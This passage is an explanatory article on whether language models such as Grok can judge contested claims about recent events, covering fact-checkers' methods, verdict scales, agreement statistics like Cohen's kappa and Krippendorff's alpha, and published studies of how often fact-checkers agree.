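# Can language models reliably adjudicate contested claims about recent events?

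## What does it mean to judge a contested claim about a recent event?

Fact-checkers are journalists who investigate public statements, called claims, and publish a judgement of their accuracy along with the evidence. The label they give a claim, such as "half true" or "false", is called a verdict. Among the best-known American outlets, FactCheck.org began in 2003, and PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker followed in 2007, according to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*.

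Since 2025, many people have been asking language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, to judge contested claims. On the social network X, anyone who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?" and Grok answers publicly, usually within seconds (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 such requests in English on X to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two. The count differs between versions of the study (Wack and Warren cite 1,555,275 for the same months), and some of the requests are meant to mock the poster.

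Many of those requests are easy to answer. The hard ones concern contested claims, that is, claims that informed people or credible sources publicly disagree about when someone asks for a verdict.

### What fact-checkers do

A fact-checker first has to choose which claims to check. In *Principles of PolitiFact*, Adair (2013) listed the tests his site applied, which excluded opinions: whether the statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it may mislead, whether it matters, whether others will repeat it, and whether an ordinary person hearing it would wonder if it was true. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies fact-checking organisations around the world, sets similar criteria in *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, with reach and importance as the main grounds for selection.

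In practice this selects for false claims. According to Ballotpedia, FactCheck.org's staff often stopped researching a claim once it turned out to be true. Wack and Warren cite an earlier count in which "true" and "mostly true" verdicts made up only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those at Snopes, another fact-checking site. By contrast, in Wack and Warren's sample of posts that people asked Grok to check in January and February 2026, Grok called 51.4% true, among the 19,042 on which it gave a true or false verdict. Those are Grok's own verdicts, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that published fact-checks are a lopsided sample of what the public wants checked.

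The next step is to decide what the claim means, which can determine the verdict before anyone has gathered much evidence. Check Your Fact's *Our Methodology* gives the example of Kirstjen Nielsen, a US homeland security secretary, who said the country stops 1,500 to 1,700 people a day trying to cross illegally. The number was accurate only if it included people turned away at official ports of entry, who were trying to enter legally. The site took the claim to rest on the word "illegally" and rated it false. A more forgiving reader could have said the number was right but the wording was sloppy.

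The routine for gathering evidence in PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* includes contacting whoever made the claim, reading what other fact-checkers have found, searching the web and specialist databases, and consulting experts. PolitiFact strongly prefers original documents to second-hand accounts. Under the IFCN code, signatories should also check every key element against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists, and set out the evidence on both sides.

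At PolitiFact, the reporter proposes a verdict, agrees on it with an editor, and takes it to a panel of three editors, where two votes decide. The panel asks whether the statement is literally true, whether it has another reading, whether the speaker proved it, and how the site has treated similar statements. Ballotpedia reports that Lucas Graves, a researcher who sat in on 25 of these meetings, found that they often took 10 to 15 minutes and occasionally took hours. Once, another editor had to replace an indecisive panelist before the panel could rule.

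Finally, the outlet publishes its reasons and sources so that readers can retrace its work and object to it. If an objection is valid, the outlet corrects the article and, if necessary, the verdict.

### Verdict scales

The set of labels open to a judge is a verdict scale. PolitiFact's has six points:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly true | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
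| Half true | Partly accurate; omits important details or takes things out of context |
| Mostly false | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

PolitiFact's ratings depend on more than accuracy. The top two both go to accurate statements, and which one a statement gets depends on how much the speaker left out. The bottom two are for inaccurate statements, with the lowest reserved for claims the editors find absurd. Angie Drobnic Holan, who edited PolitiFact, told the American Press Institute that the panel sometimes splits over whether a statement is half true or mostly true.

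FactCheck.org doesn't rate claims on a scale, and its former director Brooks Jackson objected to rating scales altogether. His example was a senator's claim that a majority of Americans are conservative. In the poll behind the claim, 40% called themselves conservative, more than chose any other label but well short of half. Nobody disputed the poll, but PolitiFact rated the claim mostly true and later half true, while Jackson would have called it false. He added that the senator would have been right to say "more likely to call themselves conservative than moderate, or liberal".

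Rating scales also differ in whether they include a rating for claims that fact-checkers can't settle. Check Your Fact has an "Unsubstantiated" label for claims made too early or based on conflicting data, and the Washington Post has had a symbol for claims that are too difficult to verify or need more time. PolitiFact has no such label among its six and instead puts the burden of proof on the speaker.

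### What a language model does with a claim

A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. In the process it learns many facts, which it stores as numerical settings spread across the whole system rather than as pages it can look up. The developer collects text up to some date, called the training cutoff, trains the model on it, and releases the model months later. The training data contains little or nothing from after the cutoff. It usually also contains little about events in the last weeks before the cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years.

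A post-cutoff claim is one whose truth depends on anything that happened after the model's training cutoff. A model can still answer it closed-book, meaning from training alone, but it can only judge whether the claim is plausible. For example, it may have learned that strikes on a certain city tend to kill dozens of people, but it has no information about yesterday's strike.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the model writes search queries, reads the documents a search engine returns, weighs them against each other and composes an answer. Under the instructions printed in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a trial of model-written correction notes on X, the model must first find the post, identify its author, look for signs of parody, and read the replies to see how other people took it. It must then search the web and X for sources that confirm or refute the claim, and list each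 link with a description of how it bears on the post. If the evidence is insufficient, it must return nothing.

A language model that checks a claim by searching the web works much as a fact-checker does at a desk. But a PolitiFact reporter also contacts the speaker and consults experts, some of whom may have published nothing on the matter. A search engine finds only what is already online, which on the morning after an event is mostly first reports and repetitions of them. In *Asking Grok*, a study of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) note that such replies arrive quickly but lack any validation by human consensus.

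### New, contested and obscure

People tend to run together three properties of a claim that make it hard in different ways.

*Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (ASL19, 2026) says that a ceasefire in the war between Iran and the US-Israeli coalition took effect on 8 April 2026. That claim is new to a model with a training cutoff in January 2026, so without search the model can only guess whether it is true. With search, checking it should be simple, since any decent account of the war gives the date. Whether a claim is new depends on the model, and this one would not be new to a later model trained on text from summer 2026.

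The claim that the United States fired the missile that hit the girls' school in Minab is contested. The strike happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Iran blamed the United States, and reporters found growing evidence that Iran was right, but in late June President Trump was still saying, "I don't think it was us." The claim would still be contested even if a model had been trained on all of the coverage. Judging it requires a way to weigh sources that contradict each other, including official ones with a stake in the answer.

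The third kind of claim is only obscure. *How We Observe*, from The Observatory, a student fact-checking project at the University of Wisconsin, gives this example of a checkable statement: "Only three counties in the state have no public ice-skating rinks." Nobody disputes this claim, and it need not be recent, but it is tedious to check. Perhaps no document lists the rinks, and someone has to contact every county. A model that gets it wrong has failed to find information rather than misjudged a dispute.

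A test that does not distinguish between these will give misleading results. A high score on new but undisputed claims shows that the search tool works, but it shows little about the model's judgement. Claims from a war are often all three.

### An invented example: "Yesterday's strike killed 40 civilians"

Suppose somebody posts this sentence the morning after an attack, and a thousand people ask a model whether it is true. The sentence raises at least four questions, though it looks like a single claim with one number, and the evidence for each question arrives at a different time.

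| Question | Evidence that could settle it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Who died? | Names from families, hospitals and burial records | Weeks to months |
| How many? | Hospital and morgue counts, later a list of names | A rough figure the same day, a firm one much later |
| Who counts as a civilian? | Each person's role, plus an agreed definition | Quickly for children, perhaps never for some adults |
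| Who fired? | Weapon fragments, video, satellite images, the attacker's own records | A likely answer in days, an official one in months or never |

The last question is not in the sentence, but almost everyone who reads such a post assumes a culprit. A fact-checker who follows Adair's rule about context would have to ask which side the speaker meant to accuse.

The timings in the table are modelled on Minab. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) traces how the death toll changed. By the end of the first day, doctors estimated that there were at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably an undercount. State media reported around 150 the next day and 168 soon afterwards. In May, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters that Iranian officials put the toll at more than 175. Airwars, a London group that records casualties, spent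 months examining open sources. It identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and put the likely total between 157 and 168. Someone who posted "at least 108" on the first evening was honestly reporting a figure that was about fifty too low.

The question of responsibility followed a different timeline. Reuters' *US investigation points to likely US responsibility in Iran school strike* reported that within about a week, US military investigators thought American forces were likely responsible, though the officials who disclosed this did not rule out new evidence pointing elsewhere. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press found that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. A careful judge could have said in early March that American forces were probably responsible, without waiting for an official finding that was still unavailable in July.

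Who counts as a civilian depends partly on evidence and partly on definition. Every Casualty's *Victim status*, a guide for organisations that document war deaths, draws on a Red Cross study of the laws of war under which civilians could be either people who take no direct part in hostilities or people who are not members of armed forces. A soldier at home on leave might be a civilian under the first definition but would not be under the second. So two investigators with the same list of the dead could report different numbers of civilians and both defend them. When sources conflict about a victim's status, some recorders publish a range, others follow the majority of sources, and others favour certain types of source, according to Every Casualty's *Rules that casualty recorders apply to assigning status*. Even with months to investigate, some keep a category for "unknown status".

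Suppose the eventual count is 34 dead, 29 of them civilians by the stricter definition. The post was right that there was a strike and that it killed many civilians, but its number was too high by about a third. A single verdict could be "half true" or "mostly false", and an editor who thinks the number was the whole point of the post might choose "false". PolitiFact considers the parts of a compound statement and then rates it as a whole, while The Observatory can rate each part separately. PolitiFact also judges a statement on the information available when it was made, so a verdict that was right by that rule can look wrong months later.

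### Marking without an answer key

This makes it awkward to test a model. The examiner has an answer key for arithmetic and, in effect, for the ceasefire date. But when people are asking about the strike claim, the only key is usually the verdicts of fact-checkers.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been running a test of this kind since February 2026. Just before publishing an article, its reporters ask several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutrally worded question about the claim, then grade the answers themselves. They found multiple errors, including models saying that pictures and footage from elsewhere were from Iran or Israel. It hardly matters that Full Fact grades against its own verdict when the error is a misplaced photograph, because the original picture can usually show where it was taken. When a model disagrees with Full Fact about a disputed death toll, however,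 it may have made a mistake, or it may have reached the same conclusion as another competent fact-checker would.

A model's raw score is hard to interpret until someone has measured how often fact-checkers agree with one another on the same claims, using the same labels. Matching a fact-checker's verdicts on 60% of claims would be a poor result if those verdicts were always right, but a second fact-checker might match the first about as often. The professional fact-checkers in *@Grok Is This True?* agreed with one another on only about six posts in ten.

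## How is agreement between judges measured?

That figure of six posts in ten is the raw agreement, the share of claims on which two judges (fact-checkers or models) give the same verdict. It is easy to compute and understand, and James (2026) calls it a useful baseline in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics. Its weakness is that judges can agree by luck. Two people who chose between "true" and "false" by flipping coins would agree on about half of all claims.

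### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the agreement that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of claims to which both judges give the same label. Expected agreement is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. If both say "false" on 90% of claims and "true" on the rest, then by chance they would both say "false" on 81% of claims (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "true" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), for an expected agreement of 0.82. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give.

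Suppose two fact-checkers rate 100 claims as true or false, and compare two ways it might turn out:

| | Lopsided claims | Balanced claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "false" | 85 | 45 |
| Both say "true" | 5 | 45 |
| They split, half each way | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The judges disagree on ten claims in both cases, but kappa nearly doubles when the labels are balanced. The same happens with real data. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of the 53 shared answers were "yes". Rebalancing the shared answers to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77. Kappa can even be negative when raw agreement is high, as in one scenario from *Observer agreement paradoxes in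 2x2 tables*.

Statisticians call this a paradox, but the low kappa reflects how rarely the fact-checkers agreed that a claim was true. In the lopsided set, they agreed on only five of the 15 claims that at least one of them called true, compared with 45 of 55 in the balanced set. Someone who labelled every claim in the lopsided set false would match either fact-checker 90% of the time but have a kappa of zero. The set contains too few true claims to show whether the two fact-checkers can recognise one.

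This is a practical problem because fact-checkers tend to pick dubious claims. Published fact-checks have few "true" verdicts, like the lopsided column, while the posts people bring to Grok look more like the balanced column, judging by Grok's own verdicts. The same two fact-checkers could be just as skilled on both sets of claims and still get a much lower kappa on the published fact-checks. Kappas from different collections of claims can be compared only if the mix of labels is similar.

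This also makes the usual verbal grades misleading. On a widely used scale from 1977, a kappa of 0.44 is "moderate" and 0.80 is "substantial", even though the fact-checkers above disagreed equally often in both cases. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) rejects universal cut-offs such as "good" and "poor" because the number of judges and the mix of labels limit how low a score can go.

Some researchers drop kappa when labels are skewed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently. On the lopsided claims, PABAK would be 0.80 and AC1 about 0.88. These scores are higher than kappa, but they don't show how rarely the fact-checkers agreed that a claim was true. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) follows a better practice and reports raw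 agreement alongside the chance-corrected scores. If a study also gives the count of each label, readers can work out what the scores leave out.

Raw agreement overstates how reliable models are because it includes matches that occur by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models in March and April 2026 on choosing the better of two answers. On JudgeBench, GPT-5.4 matched the reference label 81% of the time, excluding ties, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61.

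### More judges, and scales with an order

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa from two judges to several by comparing the verdicts on each claim in pairs. If two fact-checkers call a claim false and a third calls it half true, one of the three pairs agrees, so the claim scores one third. The observed agreement is the average score over all claims, and the expected agreement comes from all the judges' labels pooled together. The formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of verdicts on every claim.

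Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of judges and with gaps in the data, which is useful because no two outlets check all the same claims. It also lets the researcher choose how to measure disagreement, so a large difference on an ordered scale can count for more than a small one. For two judges and unordered labels, it is very close to Cohen's kappa (0.447 against 0.444 on the lopsided claims).

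PolitiFact's six labels form an ordered scale, so some disagreements are larger than others. Two judges who choose "half true" and "mostly true" nearly agree, but if they choose "true" and "pants on fire", at least one is badly wrong. Plain kappa counts both cases as the same disagreement. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's measure for two judges, gives partial credit for near misses. On a six-point scale, linear weights penalize a one-step difference a fifth as much as a disagreement between opposite ends, and quadratic weights penalize it a twenty-fifth as much. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses linear weights for its three-point ratings for the same reason.

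A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Two pairs of fact-checkers each rate 100 claims on the six-point scale. Within each pair, the fact-checkers agree on 60 claims, ten for each label. The "near-miss" pair's verdicts on the other 40 claims are one step apart, with the disagreements spread evenly along the scale. In the "reversal" pair, one fact-checker rates each of the other 40 claims "true" and the other rates it "pants on fire".

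| Score | Near-miss pair | Reversal pair |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, six labels | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Kappa, six labels | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Kappa with linear weights | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.92 | −0.18 |
| Raw agreement after merging to two labels | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Kappa after merging to two labels | 0.84 | 0.20 |

Raw agreement and unweighted kappa barely distinguish a pair of judges whose disagreements are minor from a pair who contradict each other on two claims in five. The weighted scores distinguish them clearly.

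The last two rows merge the top three labels into "true" and the bottom three into "false", as many studies do to make different outlets comparable. For the near-miss pair, this raises raw agreement from 60% to 92% without changing any verdict. Of their 40 disagreements, 32 fall within one half of the scale and now count as agreement. The other eight are between "half true" and "mostly false", so they now count as complete reversals. Merging therefore hides most small disagreements and exaggerates the rest. In a real example from *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023), people rated how engineering practices affect software quality, and counting one-step differences as agreement raised average agreement from 73.6% to 86.4% and kappa from 0.40 to 0.69.

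A statement that a model "agrees with fact-checkers 90% of the time" means little unless the reader knows how many labels were used and where any cutoff between them was set.

### Accuracy and macro F1

Studies of models often report accuracy, the share of claims on which the model's verdict matches the answer key. If the key consists of one fact-checker's verdicts, accuracy is simply raw agreement with that fact-checker, and it is inflated in the same way when one verdict is much more common than the others.

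Macro F1 scores each label separately, which is meant to prevent a model from scoring well just by choosing the most common label. For the label "true", precision is the share of the claims a model called true that are true according to the answer key, and recall is the share of the key's true claims that the model called true. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. On a set of 90 false and 10 true claims, a model that calls everything false has an accuracy of 0.90 but a macro F1 of only 0.47, because its F1 for "true" is zero.

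None of these numbers can be compared directly with a kappa. If we treat one fact-checker's verdicts on the lopsided claims as the answer key, the other's 100 verdicts have an accuracy of 0.90, a macro F1 of 0.72 and a kappa of 0.44. If a paper reported a model's macro F1 of 0.72 next to a human kappa of 0.44, the model would seem far ahead when it might be performing exactly as well as the humans.

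Guessing also scores differently on the two measures. It gives a kappa of about 0, but according to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) it can give a macro F1 as high as one divided by the number of labels, or 0.5 for true-or-false claims. Researchers also use two different formulas for macro F1. Some average the F1 scores of the labels, while others average precision and recall over the labels and then compute F1 from those averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the results can differ by as much as 0.5 and that the choice of formula can change which model ranks first.

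### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Simple arithmetic shows that a model can agree with humans more than humans agree with each other. People who build language software often assume this is impossible. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* adopts a milder form of that assumption as its main hypothesis, that human agreement approximates an upper bound.

Suppose that every claim is either true or false, and that two fact-checkers each get 90% of them right, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which adds up to 82%. The same sum works for a model of any accuracy:

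| Judge | Accuracy | Agreement with a 90%-accurate fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 80% | 74% |
| Another fact-checker | 90% | 82% |
| Flawless model | 100% | 90% |

Two fact-checkers can disagree because either one is wrong, but a flawless model disagrees with a fact-checker only when the fact-checker is wrong. On these assumptions, a model exactly as accurate as a fact-checker would score 82%, and a flawless model would score 90%.

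In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen searched for the origin of the idea that human agreement limits how well a machine can perform, with help from a professional search service. They found six papers that asserted the idea, none of which cited a source. They also found 20 systems that had scored higher than human agreement. That count calls for some caution because most of the comparisons are between a system's F1 and an agreement score, which is fair only in tasks where chance agreement is close to zero.

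Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided the problem by using the same measure throughout. They simulated two inconsistent human judges, trained a simple model on their verdicts, and tested all three on new cases. The simulated judges had a kappa of 0.16 with each other, while the model had a kappa of about 0.35 with them, because it had learned the pattern behind their verdicts without their random errors. A model that lacked information the judges were using could still agree with them less than they agreed with each other, which is the more likely situation for a model that has not yet seen the evidence about a recent event.

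Agreement between human judges does limit how accurate they can be. Two judges agree at least as often as they are both right, so if one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, their average accuracy can't be much higher than the square root of their agreement rate. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives this bound formally. Agreement of 82% caps accuracy at about 91%, close to the 90% in the example. Agreement on six posts in ten would cap it at about 77%, if each post had one correct verdict.

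### When judges share mistakes

All of this depends on judges making mistakes independently, and they often won't when they judge news. On the evening of the Minab strike, a fact-checker and a model that both relied on the first hospital count would have made the same error about the death toll.

Out of 100 claims, the 80%-accurate model from the earlier example gets 20 wrong and the 90%-accurate fact-checker gets 10 wrong. If the fact-checker's 10 mistakes are all among the model's 20, the two agree on the 80 claims they both get right and the 10 they both get wrong. Their agreement is then 90%, the same as the flawless model's in the table. If their mistakes never coincide, they agree on only 70%, even though the model is still 80% accurate.

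The distortion can also make a good model look worse than it is. Two fact-checkers who make exactly the same mistakes on 10% of claims always agree with each other. A model that makes no mistakes agrees with them only 90% of the time, so it appears less reliable than they are. Xu and colleagues prove that a model's true accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with humans, but only if the model is more likely to be right than to repeat the error when the humans are wrong. A model that finds a published fact-check and copies its verdict doesn't meet that condition, because it repeats the fact-checkers' error every time they are wrong.

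There is good evidence that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another, because the grader gives credit for mistakes it would make itself. Models used as graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

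Taking a vote among several models therefore helps less than expected. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%. These were exam questions rather than news claims, but models that search the web for breaking news may also make the same mistakes because they read the same few reports.

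### What a fair comparison requires

To compare a model fairly with fact-checkers, researchers must give both the same claims and the same choice of labels. If only the model may answer "not enough evidence", every such answer counts as a disagreement. Both must also judge from the evidence available on the same date. A model asked in June about a death toll that fact-checkers judged in March could disagree with them only because more victims had been identified since.

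A judge's agreement score also depends on whom the judge is compared with. Researchers often use the majority verdict of several people as the answer key, which tends to raise the score of anyone whose own vote helped to set it. In *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems*, three people assigned billing codes to medical records, and one of them scored about 84 out of 100 against the majority but only about 74 and 66 against the other two individually. The comparison can also favour a model if the model is compared with the majority while people are compared with each other, because a majority is steadier than any one of its members and so easier to agree with. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a model scored 168 images, and the model had a kappa of 0.73 with the majority of the four, higher than any two people had with each other.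 Against single people, the model's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58, about the same as the human average of 0.53. A like-for-like comparison leaves out each person in turn and compares both that person and the model with the remaining people.

Measured agreement also depends on which claims happen to be chosen. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports that people agreed with each other on 88.9% of 90 items and with a model on 86.7%, and concludes that the model was about as consistent with people as people were with each other. Two people labelled each item yes or no, so the underlying counts can be worked out from the published totals. The people agreed on 80 items, and the model sided with them on 73 of those and against them on seven. On the ten where they split, the model had to match one of them. From these counts, a rough 95% interval for the gap between the two figures runs from the model being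 nearly nine points worse than a person to more than four points better. Narrowing the margin to two points either way would take about a thousand items. An interval on the difference, calculated claim by claim, shows this uncertainty, which two separate averages leave out.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a model human-like if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.801 in its data. But this test gets easier to pass as the human scores vary more.

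### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the leave-one-out idea into a formal procedure for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator, meaning a person who labels items for a study. The procedure needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

Suppose fact-checkers Ana and Ben call a claim false, Carla calls it half true, and the model calls it false. The model is then compared with each fact-checker in turn, based on how many of the other two each one matches. The model does better than Carla because it matches both Ana and Ben, while she matches neither. It ties with Ana because both match Ben but not Carla, and a tie counts for both. Repeating this over all the claims gives, for each fact-checker, the share of claims on which the model did at least as well as that person,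 and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model.

A statistical test then checks whether the model's share exceeds the person's share minus an allowance. Calderon and colleagues include the allowance because models are cheaper than people, and suggest 0.2 when the people are experts. After a correction for running several tests at once, the model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

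Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. None of the datasets involved fact-checking. With an allowance of 0.2, a model can be clearly worse than an expert and still pass, given enough claims. That may be fine for sorting restaurant reviews, but it is lenient for deciding who bombed a school. Calderon and colleagues accept other allowances if the researcher can justify them, and list how serious mistakes would be as one consideration.

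This test can also give misleading results when one label is much more common than the others. When people rated the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5, they gave a 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral-7B, a small model, passed that part of the test while the other models did much worse, probably because it also gave mostly 5s. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels extra weight.

The original test needs the same people to judge every item, which busy fact-checkers seldom do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with at least three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the replacement reliably raises disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. In tests of 18 models on 20 collections, models passed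 in 35% of 201 pairings, or 47% when each used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then hardly any shared judgement for a model to preserve.

### Agreement is not truth

Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority verdict. A model therefore loses points for a correct verdict when most of the fact-checkers are wrong.

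James notes that high agreement shows people are applying a scheme consistently, but the scheme itself may be biased or oversimplified. Models can also be consistent but biased. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical answers when asked the same question again, yet favoured whichever answer was in a particular position. The order was swapped to cancel out any real difference between the answers, so an unbiased model would have chosen each position half the time. Gemini chose one position about 63% of the time, and Qwen about 69%.

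Sometimes a question has no single correct answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) examines cases in which people disagree for good reasons but researchers reduce their ratings to one official answer. Choosing a model by its agreement with such answers can lead to one up to 34% worse than other methods would select. For example, if two counts of civilians are defensible but the answer key includes only one, a competent judge that gives the other will be marked wrong.

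For some claims, later evidence, such as Airwars' list of the Minab dead, provides a better answer key than any verdict made at the time. A tester who waits for that evidence can measure the accuracy of both the fact-checkers and the model, and see whether they made the same mistakes. For a question that may never have an agreed answer, such as whether a soldier at home on leave was a civilian, a tester can measure only how often the judges agree.

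## How often do professional fact-checkers agree with one another?

When two professional fact-checkers rate the same claim on a scale of four or five labels, they choose the same label about two-thirds of the time. Some studies report near-perfect agreement, while others describe agreement as poor. Much of this variation depends on how the researchers treated disagreements and whether the fact-checkers could see each other's work.

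Most researchers have searched outlets' archives for claims that more than one outlet had checked, then compared the published verdicts. A few have had several fact-checkers rate the same items independently.

### Verdicts already in print

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. The Post's column gave misleading statements one to four "Pinocchios", with four for the worst. PolitiFact contributed 1,178 fact-checks and the Post 325. Only 77 statements appeared in both sets, so about one in ten checks (154 of 1,503) covered a statement that both outlets had checked. Those 77 statements made up nearly a quarter of the Post's checks.

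The two outlets gave 49 of the 77 statements (64%) the same rating on a common five-point scale, for a kappa of 0.47. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the "half true" to "mostly false" range. They gave similar ratings to another 22 statements, and counting those as agreement would raise the rate to 92%.

An earlier draft gave a kappa of 0.52, but the published figure replaces it. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) reprinted the abstract with the earlier figure. According to the journalism institute Poynter (2017), the draft revived an old argument among fact-checkers about whether to use ratings at all.

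*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two outlets' checks of Donald Trump's statements during his first term as president. The Post had built a database of 30,573 false or misleading statements by Trump. PolitiFact had rated 513 of his statements "half true" or worse, and 77.4% of those were also in the Post's database. This overlap is far larger than the one Lim found, mainly because the Post was trying to record every false or misleading statement.

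For 109 statements graded by both PolitiFact and the Washington Post, the correlation between the grades was 0.45. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) The outlets agreed almost perfectly on the claims that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire". Claims that PolitiFact rated "half true" got between two and four Pinocchios from the Post, with no obvious pattern. Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection got four Pinocchios from the Post and a "half true" from PolitiFact, which gave him some credit for an award he received after donating land.

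Markowitz and colleagues also conclude that the outlets agreed almost completely on the simpler question of whether a statement was true or false, but the evidence for this is thinner. The Post's database contained only statements that the Post had judged false or misleading, so the best available test was to search it for the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "true" or "mostly true". Only one turned up, but the Post may never have written about the other 63, rather than agreeing with PolitiFact about them.

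In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, Markowitz and colleagues found 21 that FactCheck.org had also covered and eight, all among those 21, that Snopes had covered too. The outlets did not conflict over the truth or falsity of any of these statements. If they conflicted on one statement in ten overall, a sample of 21 would still show no conflicts about one time in nine.

Fact-checking of a 2016 presidential debate comes closer to the conditions of breaking news. Students at Duke University's Reporters' Lab logged the fact-checks that seven news organisations published during and immediately after the debate. According to Tucker's *In live presidential debate coverage, fact-checkers draw similar conclusions* (2016), the seven checked 81 claims, 24 of which were checked by more than one organisation. They disagreed on three of those 24. One was Trump's accusation that Hillary Clinton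 deleted 33,000 emails after receiving a subpoena, which Politico rated "misleading", the New York Times "mostly true" and PolitiFact "half true".

The outlets reached these verdicts quickly, but some of the claims were old. Six outlets rejected Trump's statement that he had opposed the Iraq War from the beginning, a claim he had made throughout the campaign and that fact-checkers had settled long before. Several outlets tweeted links to their earlier work. Some gave no ratings, so the students had to decide whether two short analyses conflicted, which is a looser test than comparing labels.

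Two older lines of research seem to contradict each other, but they compared different things. Michelle Amazeen found that fact-checkers' verdicts on political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential elections were consistent, as Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) recount in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015), in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, found substantial differences in how PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Post's Fact Checker covered three broad disputes: whether climate change exists, how much influence racism has, and what the national debt will lead to. The outlets agreed about climate change and differed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had looked at racism. Two outlets can check the same claim in an advertisement, but on a subject as broad as the consequences of the national debt, they can reach different conclusions by checking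 different statements, without ever disagreeing about the same one.

### One conflict in 749 claims

Lee and colleagues collected 22,349 fact-checks that Snopes and PolitiFact published between January 2016 and August 2022. A program compared the outlets' short summaries of the claims and paired those whose wording was similar enough. It found a PolitiFact match for 749 Snopes claims, about 6% of the Snopes total.

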